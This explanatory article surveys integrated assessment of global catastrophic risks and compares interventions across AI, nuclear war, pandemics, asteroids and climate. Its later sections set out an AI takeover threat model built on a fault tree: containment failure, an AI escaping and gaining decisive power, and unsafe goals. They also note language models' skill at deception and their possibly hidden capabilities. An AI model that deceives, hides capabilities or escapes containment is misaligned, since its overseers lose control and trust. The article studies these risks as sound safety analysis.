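# Integrated assessment of global catastrophic risks, including AI

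## What is an integrated assessment of global catastrophic risk?

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that significantly harms or destroys human civilization at the global scale. Common examples are nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroid collisions and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Most research examines one risk at a time. An integrated assessment of GCR would study all of them together, along with the actions that could reduce them, to find out which actions lower the total risk most. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, both from the field of risk analysis, developed the idea at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small nonprofit think tank they founded in 2011.

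An integrated assessment of global catastrophic risk addresses the practical question of whether someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should work on, for example, AI or global warming. *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (Baum, 2015) described two camps. One believes emerging technologies such as AI and synthetic biology pose the biggest risks, and favours work such as research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe for people. The other believes global warming is the biggest risk and favours a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade system. Baum had no answer to the question yet, and thought it poor form to guess before doing the research.

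Studies of single risks cannot show which actions would reduce overall risk the most. A study of AI can rank ways to make AI safer, and a study of climate policy can rank taxes and subsidies, but a donor who has read both still does not know whether the best option on one list is better than the best option on the other. The order within each list may also be wrong, because an action that reduces one risk can increase another. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Global Catastrophes*, give the example of nuclear power, which lowers the risk from climate change but raises the risk from nuclear weapons, an effect that a climate study limited to emissions would miss.

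### An older term from environmental policy

Environmental researchers were using the term "integrated assessment" well before GCRI existed. *Integrated assessment and environmental policy making* (Parson 1995) defines assessment as presenting knowledge from research in a way that helps someone with responsibilities evaluate possible actions or think about a problem. This normally involves no new science. An assessment is integrated if it brings together, and makes coherent, information from more domains than good research in a single discipline would cover. Policy makers had been asking for such work since the early 1970s, on the ozone layer and then on acid rain. By the 1990s climate change dominated the field, and "integrated" had mostly come to mean "end to end". Modellers joined emissions, atmospheric concentrations, climatic change and the resulting damage into one causal chain, usually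 inside one computer model.

GCRI's project is different because an assessment of GCR has to consider many risks together, each with its own causes and experts, whereas a climate model follows one risk from its cause to its harm. Parson saw that the climate models were implicitly written for a single national or global decision maker. An assessment of GCR has the same problem, because no one has authority over AI laboratories, nuclear arsenals and power stations all at once.

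### The project GCRI announced

Baum (2015) launched the assessment as GCRI's flagship project in *February Newsletter*. The institute had previously both done its own research and tried to lead a wider research community. It would now concentrate on finding the best ways to reduce the risk. The plan Baum published that month had three steps.

1. Analyse the risks: how likely each catastrophe is and when, how severe it would be, and how the risks interact.
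2. Evaluate the actions, which GCRI also calls interventions: how much each reduces the risk, at what cost, and what moral and legal issues it raises.
3. Compare the actions with what people are already doing, to find those that could use more support. Baum calls this "additionality".

The third step matters when choosing between work on AI and work on global warming. An extra researcher might achieve more on the smaller risk if fewer people were working on it.

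Alongside its research, GCRI planned stakeholder engagement with people in government, industry, academia and the media who could carry out the actions. GCRI would share its findings with them and learn which actions they could reasonably take. Baum had already concluded that the best action varies from person to person because people differ in their abilities and opportunities, so the choice between AI and global warming may have no single correct answer. That conclusion is more useful to an engineer or a climate lawyer than to a foundation, which must still choose between the two because it can fund either.

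The plan was large for an institute with one full-time staff member, as Baum (2015) told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that March. When asked how the project would differ from *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, a survey the Global Challenges Foundation had just published, Baum said the project would focus much more on interventions.

The main statement of the idea came two years later in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018), a paper for a colloquium at the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper reduces the assessment to four core questions: which risks there are, how large each one is, which actions would lower the risk, and how much each action would lower it. Existing efforts are no longer a separate question, but they affect the answer to the last one, because taking an action that somebody else would have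 taken anyway does not lower the risk any further.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

GCRI's definition, which also appears in *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, sets no minimum number of deaths. Baum and Barrett cite two definitions that do set a minimum. One requires the death of a quarter of humanity, and the other puts the threshold somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths, or between a billion and a trillion dollars of damage. Baum and Barrett find such thresholds arbitrary and judge an event by whether it changes the long-term trajectory, the course of total human welfare over the distant future. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines GCR in much the same way.

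They think "permanent catastrophe" would be the most precise term for an event that permanently lowers total welfare. They are wary of "existential catastrophe" because it suggests that something has ceased to exist, whereas a civilization can survive and still lose most of its future. But they do not insist on their term, and they think the field is wise to avoid fights over terminology.

### The ethical premise

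To say that one action is better than another, the assessment needs a measure of better. Baum and Barrett use expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action a,

EV(a) = Σ P(c) ∫∫ V(c, s, t) ds dt, where V(c, s, t) = U(c, s, t) × D(c, s, t)

Here c is a possible consequence and P(c) is its probability, which must mean its probability given action a, since otherwise every action would score the same. V is the value of that consequence at place s and time t. The double integral adds up this value over all places and times, and the sum over c adds up the resulting totals, each weighted by its probability. U is utility, which usually means welfare or quality of life. D is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that allows welfare to count for less if it is far away, in the future, or part of a particular outcome.

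Baum and Barrett set D = 1 throughout, so that all welfare counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs. They note that this view has both rigorous support and detractors, and do not argue for it at length.

The choice of D greatly changes the estimated value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose eight billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁸ person-years. Without discounting, an action that cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth 8 × 10¹² person-years, or a hundred billion lives of eighty years. If D instead shrinks by 2% a year, the whole billion years weigh about as much as fifty undiscounted years, and the same action is worth about 400,000 person-years, or 5,000 lives, which is twenty million times less.

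The premise can also make it impossible to rank actions. Baum and Barrett observe that if there is any chance civilization could last forever, the expected value of reducing GCR is arguably infinite. Two actions of infinite value would tie even if one reduced the risk a thousand times more than the other. To avoid this, they compare changes in probability per unit of cost, which is also how they choose actions under a budget.

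### Three ways a catastrophe can go

Baum and Barrett picture the stakes as a graph, with time along the bottom and the total welfare of everyone then alive on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the value of the future. On the status quo trajectory the curve levels off and runs on until the warming Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, in roughly a billion years. It could also climb far higher, through space colonization or a radical technological breakthrough. A catastrophe bends it in one of three ways:

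- **Extinction.** The curve drops to zero and stays there.
- **Survival without recovery.** Some people live on in a permanently diminished state until Earth becomes uninhabitable. The loss is close to that of extinction, though not quite as large.
- **Recovery.** After a collapse that may kill billions, civilization climbs back to something like its present state. If it would never have gone beyond that state anyway, the loss is small next to the other two.

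Recovery from a catastrophe involves a much greater loss if it delays a later expansion. According to Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a late start makes no difference to civilization's eventual size if it grows until it reaches a fixed ceiling, but leaves it permanently smaller if growth stops at a fixed date.

They also think that anything like the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, given the record of past extinctions and the pace of technological change. This makes the status quo a weaker baseline for measuring the loss from a catastrophe. That loss is the difference between two futures, and nobody can describe either with much confidence.

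### The dispute with Parfit and Bostrom

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. According to Baum and Barrett, he held that the difference between the two wars is much larger than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. They reply that this assumes the surviving 1% would recover quickly, with no lasting loss. If the survivors never recover, killing 99% may be nearly as bad as extinction.

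The disagreement depends on how bad the 99% catastrophe is compared with extinction. Let the loss from extinction be 1 and the average loss from the 99% catastrophe be q, counting the chance that the survivors fail to recover. Going from 99% to everyone then adds a loss of 1 − q. This is larger than q only if q is below one half, and *much* larger only if q is close to zero.

This is an empirical question, and Baum and colleagues offer tentative odds. They expect survivors who lose agriculture to redevelop it in most cases, helped by surviving crops, books and memory. They think lost industry is about as likely to stay lost as to return. Industry arose only once, in Britain, perhaps through an unusual coincidence of conditions, and people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. But the ruins of cities would hold plenty of refined metal, and survivors could still use hydropower.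 On those odds, q would be near one half for a catastrophe that destroys industry, which would make extinction about twice as bad as such a catastrophe rather than vastly worse. However, a single industrial revolution is weak evidence for any estimate of these odds.

Baum and Barrett disagree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about smaller events. By their account, Bostrom played down the 1918 influenza and the two world wars because they barely show on a graph of world population since 1900. Baum and Barrett argue that an event should be judged by how the future would have gone without it, rather than by its visibility on a graph, because even a proportionately small loss becomes enormous if it persists.

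The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bostrom's concept of existential risk already covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so it includes a collapse without recovery. Baum and colleagues also list Bostrom among those who would give priority to any catastrophe with significant long-term harm. The two sides still disagree about harm that is permanent but modest. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supports Baum and Barrett on this point with an example in which a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse at every later time. In expectation, the future is worth 99% of its full value without the world government and 95% with it. Anyone who considers only existential catastrophe would wrongly choose the world government, despite its lower expected value.

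Baum and Barrett consider an extreme choice between saving one life for certain and taking a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the gamble saves less than one living person on average, so the case for it depends entirely on future generations. But the one life saved may have lasting effects too, and Baum and Barrett conclude that the gamble is not obviously better and call the comparison an open question. This is awkward for their own method, because if single deaths can alter the distant future, there is no natural point at which the assessment can stop counting effects.

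### What is left without the premise

Few people seem to weigh the distant future as the equation does. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, cites a study in which people discounted lives saved in 100 years at 8% a year. At that rate, one life saved today counts as much as about 2,200 saved a century from now, and lives saved in the year one million count for practically nothing.

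Much of the case still holds, because most of the catastrophes could happen soon. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, test this with the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety. They consider measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing under $400 billion over ten years, and assume that together these lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, and a steep discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

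The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a conservative figure but do not derive. On the same cautious assumptions, the measures would break even for Americans now alive at a reduction of just under 0.08 points, so 0.1 points leaves only a small margin. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and at that figure the benefits would be several times the cost.

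Baum surveys the risks one category at a time and reaches a similar conclusion, that people could probably remove a large majority of the total risk without any appeal to the far future. Baum did not quantify the risks, so this is a judgment from examples. The exceptions are the actions that demand the most sacrifice, such as giving up a promising technology, keeping islands under permanent quarantine, or building advanced refuges. Baum argues that some of these make sense only for someone who cares about the far future.

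Discounting can also change the order of priorities. To someone who counts only the next few decades, extinction is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and the survivors' chances of rebuilding industry in a thousand years hardly matter. They would still need to know which actions reduce the total risk, and would want the same facts about probabilities and costs, but would weight those facts differently.

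Baum and Barrett concede that enormous values may not persuade people who do not try to maximize value, including those whose ethics centre on duties or character and the many who follow no formal theory. Someone who believes in duties can still use the answers to the four questions as information but refuse some actions, however much risk they would remove. The expected value equation has no term for such a refusal, but the 2015 plan allows for one in its second step, which is to identify the moral and legal issues each action raises.

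## How does it compare actions that affect several risks at once?

Baum and Barrett compare actions by their expected cost-effectiveness, meaning the reduction in expected catastrophic harm that each brings per unit of cost. For an action a,

ECE(a) = X · [Pgc(\*) − Pgc(a)] / C(a)

Pgc(\*) is the probability of global catastrophe if nobody takes action a, and Pgc(a) is the probability if somebody does. X is the severity of a global catastrophe. C(a) is the full cost of the action. If a government is able to act but reluctant, for example, C(a) includes the money and staff time spent persuading it.

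X, the value of preventing a global catastrophe, is the same for every action, so it cancels when one action's score is divided by another's. The ranking then depends only on each action's cost and its effect on the probability of catastrophe. This is convenient because published estimates of X range from $10 billion to infinity (Barrett, 2017, *Value of GCR Information*).

Baum and Barrett acknowledge two problems, which they leave to a more complete analysis. Using a single X treats all catastrophes as equally severe, although extinction is a greater loss than a collapse followed by recovery. Also, if X is infinite, it may not cancel, since infinity divided by infinity is not simply one.

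The formula has to allow for actions that make an event less harmful without preventing it. Barrett does this by counting an event as a global catastrophe only if its harm exceeds a threshold. Food stocks may keep the harm from an asteroid impact below that threshold, in which case they lower Pgc, just as deflecting the asteroid would.

### Choosing under a budget

A funder with limited money has to choose a set of actions. Baum and Barrett treat this as a knapsack problem, named after the traveller who must fill a bag of fixed size with the most valuable combination of items. The most valuable single item may be a poor choice if it fills the space of two smaller ones that are worth more together.

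In an invented example, AI has a 5% probability of causing a global catastrophe over some period, nuclear war 3% and a pandemic 2%. The probability of at least one catastrophe is about 10% (9.7% if the risks are independent, because adding the probabilities double-counts cases in which more than one happens). A funder has 10 units of money and three possible actions, and must pay for each in full or not at all.

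| Action | Cost | Cut in risk, in percentage points | Cut per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer AI design | 6 | 1.2 (AI) | 0.20 |
| Resilience | 5 | 0.9 (0.45 nuclear war, 0.45 pandemic) | 0.18 |
| Arms control | 5 | 0.8 (nuclear war) | 0.16 |

Safer AI design has the best ratio, but funding it leaves 4 units, too little for either of the others, and the total risk falls by only 1.2 points. Arms control and resilience together use the whole budget, and their separate effects add up to 1.7 points. The combined cut is smaller because both act on nuclear war. Resilience removes 15% of the nuclear risk, and once arms control has lowered that risk from 3% to 2.2%, 15% of it is 0.33 points instead of 0.45. The pair therefore cuts 1.58 points, still well above 1.2.

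Barrett suggests the simpler rule of buying the most cost-effective action first, then the next, until the money runs out. An exact search may be impractical, since twenty actions already allow more than a million combinations. The simple rule fails in the example because the actions are expensive relative to the budget. With 11 units, following it would lead the funder to buy both safer AI design and resilience, which together cut 2.1 points.

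The result also depends on the assumption of equal severity. If an AI catastrophe were a third worse than the other two, safer AI design alone would be the better use of money. That difference is small compared with the one between extinction and a collapse that destroys industry. Extinction is about twice as bad, based on tentative odds that industry could be rebuilt.

### Actions that lower several risks

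Baum and Barrett sort the risks into four categories, partly because one action often works across a whole category.

| Category | Examples of risks | Examples of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Climate change, biodiversity loss | Clean energy, clean agriculture |
| Technology disasters | AI, biotechnology, geoengineering | Safe designs, technology governance |
| Large-scale violence | Nuclear war, biological war, bioterrorism | Arms control, better international relations |
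| Natural disasters | Pandemics, asteroid collisions, solar storms | Prevention, societal resilience |

Energy and farming drive most of the environmental risks, so shifting to clean energy or away from animal products helps with several of them, though not with toxic industrial chemicals. Better relations between rival states reduce every kind of large-scale violence. Safe design is more specific, since a safety feature for an AI system doesn't make a virus laboratory safer. A single treaty, however, could set rules on precaution and oversight for both.

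Societal resilience helps against several categories of risk. One form keeps civilization running during a disaster, for example through spare capacity in supply chains, which many kinds of catastrophe would disrupt. The other helps survivors if civilization fails, through food stockpiles and ways of growing food locally. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions can all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so the same stockpiles would be useful after any of them. Some measures are narrower, such as hardening the electricity grid, which protects mainly against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear weapon. Resilience doesn't help against a disaster that kills everyone at the outset, as a hostile artificial superintelligence might.

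Baum and Barrett call this a risk-risk synergy, and it makes the ranking less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Suppose the funder in the example had swapped two estimates, and nuclear war is actually the 2% risk and a pandemic the 3% risk. If each action still removes the same share of each risk, arms control cuts 0.53 percentage points instead of 0.8. The cut from resilience hardly changes, going from 0.9 to 0.975.

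A study of only one risk can miss most of the value of an action that affects several. In a deliberately simple model, Barrett compared a $7.5 billion programme to track and redirect asteroids with a year's food for all of humanity, at $1.8 trillion. When he counted only the risk from asteroids and comets, the asteroid programme was about twenty times as cost-effective as the food. When he added nuclear war, the food became about two and a half times as cost-effective as the asteroid programme.

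The reversal comes almost entirely from a rough guess at the probability of nuclear war, which Barrett offers only as an illustration. Barrett also ignores budget limits. A funder with $10 billion could not buy the full stockpile, however cost-effective it was, and would need to know whether storing food for a small part of humanity protected civilization equally well per dollar.

### Actions that lower one risk and raise another

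Suppose the funder considers a fourth action, which cuts nuclear and pandemic risk by a combined 1.0 point but raises AI risk by x points. Total risk falls by 0.6 points if x is 0.4, but rises by 1 point if x is 2. Evaluating a risk-risk tradeoff like this takes much more accurate estimates than evaluating a synergy, because an error can change whether the action appears to raise or lower total risk. Launching a superintelligence is an extreme case, since it might prevent other catastrophes or cause one itself.

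The most detailed study of an action that reduces one risk but increases another is Baum's (2019) *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. It examines whether a plan to use nuclear explosives to deflect an asteroid would reduce the risk of a collision by more than it increased the risk of violent conflict.

For asteroid risk, Baum counted only the protection that nuclear explosives add to other deflection methods. If space agencies also use those methods, they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are rare but very severe. For conflict risk, Baum considered how a nuclear deflection programme might affect disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in war. This effect is much harder to estimate because experts disagree even about its direction. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive, but they may also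 deter one.

Baum reached no firm conclusion about whether nuclear deflection would increase or decrease total risk, and thought the framework more valuable than any particular number. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the study, Baum judged with low confidence that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk.

In Barrett's illustrative figures, a nuclear catastrophe is on average about forty-four times as likely in a given year as one caused by an asteroid or comet, which helps to explain why a programme's effect on conflict matters so much. A programme that removed the entire impact risk would still do net harm if it raised the nuclear risk by a little over 2%. Nobody can measure an effect on nuclear war that precisely, so Baum's caution seems right. Equally, a programme that improved deterrence enough to cut the nuclear risk by 2% would be worth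 having even if it never had to stop an asteroid.

The choice could also arise under time pressure. In a 2025 exercise about a fictional asteroid, SMPAG (2025), the group through which space agencies coordinate such missions, warned that a delay in choosing which way to push the asteroid might leave nuclear explosives as the only workable option. A government that had ruled them out because of the risk of conflict would then have to weigh a possible future war against a known collision. Baum returned to the subject in 2021, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* describes an "acute shortage" of analysis that cuts across risks.

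### From lists of risks to systems of risks

The worked example assumes that the analyst can list the risks and actions and specify how much each action affects each risk. Baum and Barrett think this is too simple, because an action's effect on one risk may depend on what happens with the others. They therefore rephrase their core questions to ask about systems of risks and suites of actions.

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines a case where a list would mislead. To counter global warming, governments might spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, a form of geoengineering that could cost as little as several billion dollars a year. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. Computer simulations suggest that if the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise by around 2 °C per decade, ten times as fast as they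 were rising in 2013.

The scenario assumes that a collapse interrupts the spraying, because a functioning society would have every reason to continue. If many countries ran the programme together, the collapse would have to be worse than either world war, since both wars left some industrial countries with their technology intact. A pandemic or nuclear war might be severe enough. Survivors would be farming by hand in a climate changing so fast that they might not know which crops to plant. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, but they call this part of the scenario a crude sketch and allow that survivors might adapt and rebuild.

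The decision rule is to choose whichever option makes the permanent destruction of civilization less likely. It favors geoengineering only if the danger of a double catastrophe is smaller than the danger from climate change without geoengineering. Baum concluded in Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* that whether climate engineering is a good idea depends on how likely other catastrophes are. An analyst who treated geoengineering only as a climate issue would leave out the probability of a pandemic. Preventing pandemics is also more valuable in a world that relies on constant spraying.

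An institution can connect risks in the same way. Baum (2026) describes an August 2026 report, written with four colleagues, on the part militaries play in developing technology, damaging the environment and managing catastrophes, as well as in fighting wars.

### Why independent catastrophes still interact

Judging each catastrophe-prevention policy separately would be a mistake even if no catastrophe could cause or worsen another. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society may do best to avert only some catastrophes, even if averting each one, taken alone, is worth more than it costs.

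Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will both strike at a known future date unless averted. Each would halve consumption (everything people use and enjoy). Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. People would give up 40% to avert one if the other were still going to happen, so averting either one seems worthwhile. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, less than the 80% that the two separate amounts add up to.

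Once people have paid for the first project, they are poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. The second project is then worth only 33% of what they have left, less than its cost of 35%. On Martin and Pindyck's welfare measure, averting neither catastrophe scores −5, averting both −4.73, and averting exactly one −4.62.

In their full model they sum this up as "benefits add, costs multiply". Each project has a benefit B and a cost K, both measured as proportional changes in welfare, and society should choose the set of projects that maximizes

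(1 + sum of the B's) / product of the (1 + K)'s

If society is already going to avert one catastrophe, with benefit B₁, it should avert a second only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, so a more valuable first project makes the second harder to justify. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to avert alone, and averting all three is better still, but the best choice is to avert only the second and third. Starting with the best single project therefore fails here, as it did in the knapsack problem, but the limit comes from the spending's effect on people's welfare rather than from a fixed budget.

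Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. If society faces many small catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, it should avert only about seventeen of them, or six if people are more averse to risk.

The result depends on assuming that catastrophes strike at random at a known average rate, can recur, and permanently reduce consumption each time. It also assumes that people's risk aversion is above a certain level, as is standard in economics, and that society pays for each project through a permanent tax on consumption. If the costs and benefits were both changes in the growth rate instead, the projects would not interact and each could be evaluated separately. Martin and Pindyck consider that version less reasonable.

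The effect is negligible for a foundation that spends a few million dollars, because its spending does not make the world noticeably poorer, but it matters for governments considering programmes that take up several per cent of the economy. The model also fits extinction badly, since extinct people cannot lose consumption a second time. The basic warning does not depend on those details, but few economists seem to have acted on it. Ten years later, *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reported that most economic models still treated hazards independently.

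### When research is worth more than action

In the worked example, suppose the funder thinks x, the increase in AI risk from the fourth action, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 2 points. The action then raises total risk by 0.2 points on average, so the funder should refuse it. If research could reveal x first, the funder would act only if x were 0.4. This would reduce total risk by 0.6 points half the time, or 0.3 points on average.

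Barrett's measure of the value of such research is the most that a funder should pay for it. This is the amount w at which the research, together with the action it leads to, cuts exactly as much risk per dollar as the best action available without the research:

w = C₀ × (R₁ / R₀) − C₁

C₀ and R₀ are the cost and risk reduction of the best action before the research, and C₁ and R₁ are those of the best action after it. If the best action now costs 6 and cuts risk by 1.2 points, and the funder expects research to identify one that costs 5 and cuts it by 1.4, then the most the funder should pay for the research is w = 6 × (1.4 / 1.2) − 5 = 2. If the research costs more than that, the funder should go ahead with the action already known.

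Nobody knows in advance what the research will find, so Barrett runs the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges and takes the average. For the choice between asteroid tracking and food stockpiles, perfect information is worth about $400 million if the analysis leaves out nuclear war and about $2 billion if it includes nuclear war. The example is only illustrative, and these figures are upper limits because real research never removes all uncertainty.

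Barrett says that, under this measure, research can have positive value even if the best action is expected to stay the same. This is odd because in ordinary decision analysis, information that cannot change a choice has no value to the person choosing. A funder should therefore be wary of any part of the $2 billion that comes from counting value in this way.

Barrett also proposes using the measure to plan the assessment. Analysts would begin with a broad, shallow model of all the main risks and actions, with only rough upper and lower limits on each number. They would then calculate which uncertainties were most worth reducing and start their detailed research with those.

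## How does it assess the risks from artificial intelligence?

The 5% probability of an AI catastrophe in the funder's example was only an illustration. A real estimate is hard to make because nobody has built an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much more intelligent than humans, so there are no past cases to count. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, break an ASI catastrophe into conditions that researchers can examine one at a time. They use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down to the conditions that must hold for it to happen. Safety engineers also use fault trees for nuclear power plants.

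### Six conditions for a catastrophe

The model, called ASI-PATH, covers one route to superintelligence. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware, each version produces a more intelligent one, and the process ends in an ASI. The ASI gains the capacity to take over the world if three conditions hold:

1. An ASI of this kind is possible.
2. Someone creates a seed AI that starts to improve itself.
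3. Containment fails, so nothing stops the AI from becoming superintelligent and gaining decisive power over people.

It then causes a catastrophe if three more hold:

4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not adopt safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

Researchers disagree about the fifth and sixth conditions. Some expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative. Others reply that almost any simple goal is dangerous, since even an AI built to play chess might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom argues that nothing could deter an ASI that already had decisive power, in which case the sixth condition always holds.

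Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought that a rigorous estimate would take much more research. With invented numbers for the six conditions, in order, the calculation would be

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.097

or about 9.7%. If better confinement lowered the third number from 0.6 to 0.4, the total would fall to 6.5%. That cut of 3.2 percentage points is what the cost-effectiveness formula needs. The same absolute improvement is worth more on a condition that is already less likely to hold. Taking 0.1 off a probability of 0.5 removes a fifth of the total risk, while taking 0.1 off 0.9 removes only a ninth.

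Each number has to be a conditional probability, the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones do. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build the seed AI. Containment fails 30% of the time for the careful developer and 90% for the careless one, while attempts to give the AI safe goals fail 20% of the time for the careful developer and 80% for the careless one. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, as in the calculation above. But both safeguards fail together 39% of the time, more than the 30% you get by multiplying the averages, because the careless developer accounts for most of the failures of each kind. The chance that the goals are unsafe, given that containment has failed, is therefore 65%. Using 0.65 instead of 0.5 raises the total from 9.7% to 12.6%.

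The risk estimate depends as much on how the conditions combine as on their probabilities. Containment has two parts: keeping the AI from becoming superintelligent, and restraining it if it does. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if one part "or" the other fails, then explain that the AI must both become superintelligent and escape. The second version makes more sense, since either safeguard would be enough if it worked. If the two parts fail independently with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, containment fails 60% of the time under the second version and 95% under the first.

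Barrett and Baum deliberately leave open how two ways of giving an AI safe goals combine. Developers could build safety measures into the seed AI before launch or correct its goals while it improves itself, and nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or both are necessary. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 25% if one is enough and 75% if both are necessary. The total risk is then 4.9% or 14.6%, respectively. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each possibility, which at least keeps the disagreement visible.

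### Where actions fit on the tree

Barrett and Baum place five types of action on the tree.

| Action | Intended effect | Conditions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Stop or redirect risky projects, or require containment | 2, 3 |
| Safety research | Find ways to give AI safe goals | 4 |
| Human enhancement | Help people keep up with a gradually improving AI | 3 |
| Confinement | Limit what an AI can do to the outside world | 3 |
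| AI enforcement | Use some AI systems to stop others from gaining power | 3 |

The list is illustrative, and each action has weaknesses. A national review board cannot inspect secret or foreign projects. Enhanced humans might build an unsafe ASI themselves. Human enhancement would also not help in a "hard takeoff", where the AI improves too fast for anyone to intervene.

A seed AI built early would run on slower hardware, so it might improve more gradually and be easier to contain, but its developers would have had less time to work out safe goals. If building it early cut the chance of containment failure from 0.6 to 0.5 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.5 to anything above 0.6, the total risk would increase.

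### Should anyone launch a superintelligence?

A safe ASI might prevent nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes. Baum and Barrett therefore argue that the decision to launch one depends on both the danger of the ASI itself and how dangerous the world would be without it. They call this a great dilemma for whoever has to decide.

The 9.7% figure is the wrong one for this decision, because it includes a 50% chance that nobody creates a seed AI. Someone about to launch one should set that factor to 1. The other invented numbers then give four outcomes:

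| Outcome of the launch | Probability |
|---|---|
| ASI turns out to be impossible | 10% |
| ASI is possible, but containment works | 36% |
| ASI could take over, but causes no catastrophe | 35% |
| ASI takes over and causes a catastrophe | 19% |

If the third outcome ends all other catastrophic risk and the first two leave it unchanged, the total risk with the launch is 0.194 + 0.46r, where r is the probability of some other catastrophe without the launch. Launching therefore lowers the total risk only if r is above about 36%. In the funder's example, nuclear war and pandemics together come to about 5%, so launching would raise the total risk to about 22%. If other catastrophes were 50% likely, launching would cut the total risk to about 42%.

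These assumptions favor the launch in one respect, because Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe for humanity. Anyone who disagrees would have to count much of the third outcome as a loss. The assumptions may also be too harsh on the launch, since a contained ASI could still do a lot of good, or a lot of harm, depending on who controlled it.

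Waiting can be better than either launching an AI now or never launching one, even in a world dangerous enough to justify a launch. In the world where other catastrophes are 50% likely over a century, with the risk spread evenly, suppose ten years of research would halve the chance that the AI has unsafe goals. People would face a 7% risk from other catastrophes while waiting, but the total risk over the century would be about 36%, compared with 42% for launching at once.

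A single developer may not be able to wait safely, because a competitor could launch first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries jointly halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications. Enforcing such a halt has its own risks. In 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that governments be willing to bomb rogue data centres. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) pointed out that such a policy could increase the risk of nuclear war, since some leading AI countries have nuclear weapons.

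### The 2024 assessment of language models

The fault tree described a hypothetical machine. By 2024 people were worried about real ones: large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Baum compared what these models could do with what earlier researchers thought an AI would need for a takeover. The comparison uses a simple formula:

R = PT(C1…C6) × PK(C7)

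R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a given AI system or group of systems. PT is the probability that they are able to take over, which depends on six capabilities, C1 to C6. PK is the probability that, if able, they would take over and cause a catastrophe, which depends on their goals, C7. The two factors roughly match the two halves of the fault tree, but Baum dropped the requirement of superintelligence because what matters is whether a system can take over.

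| Characteristic | Baum's finding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| C1. Intelligence amplification | Models could improve themselves in narrow areas, but companies' own research drove progress |
| C2. Strategizing | Poor, even on simple planning tasks |
| C3. Social manipulation | Some skill at deception, shown in games and anecdotes |
| C4. Hacking | Useful to human hackers, but not autonomous |
| C5. Technology research | Useful to human scientists, but prone to false results |
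| C6. Economic productivity | Promising, but too unreliable to run an economy |
| C7. Dangerous goals | Unresolved |

Strategizing, which Baum considered arguably the most important capability, was among the weakest. For example, GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, struggled to write sentences that still made sense when their word order was reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob." Baum concluded that PT was low, perhaps very low. It was not zero, because the models might have undiscovered capabilities or be hiding some, and because nobody knows for certain what a takeover requires.

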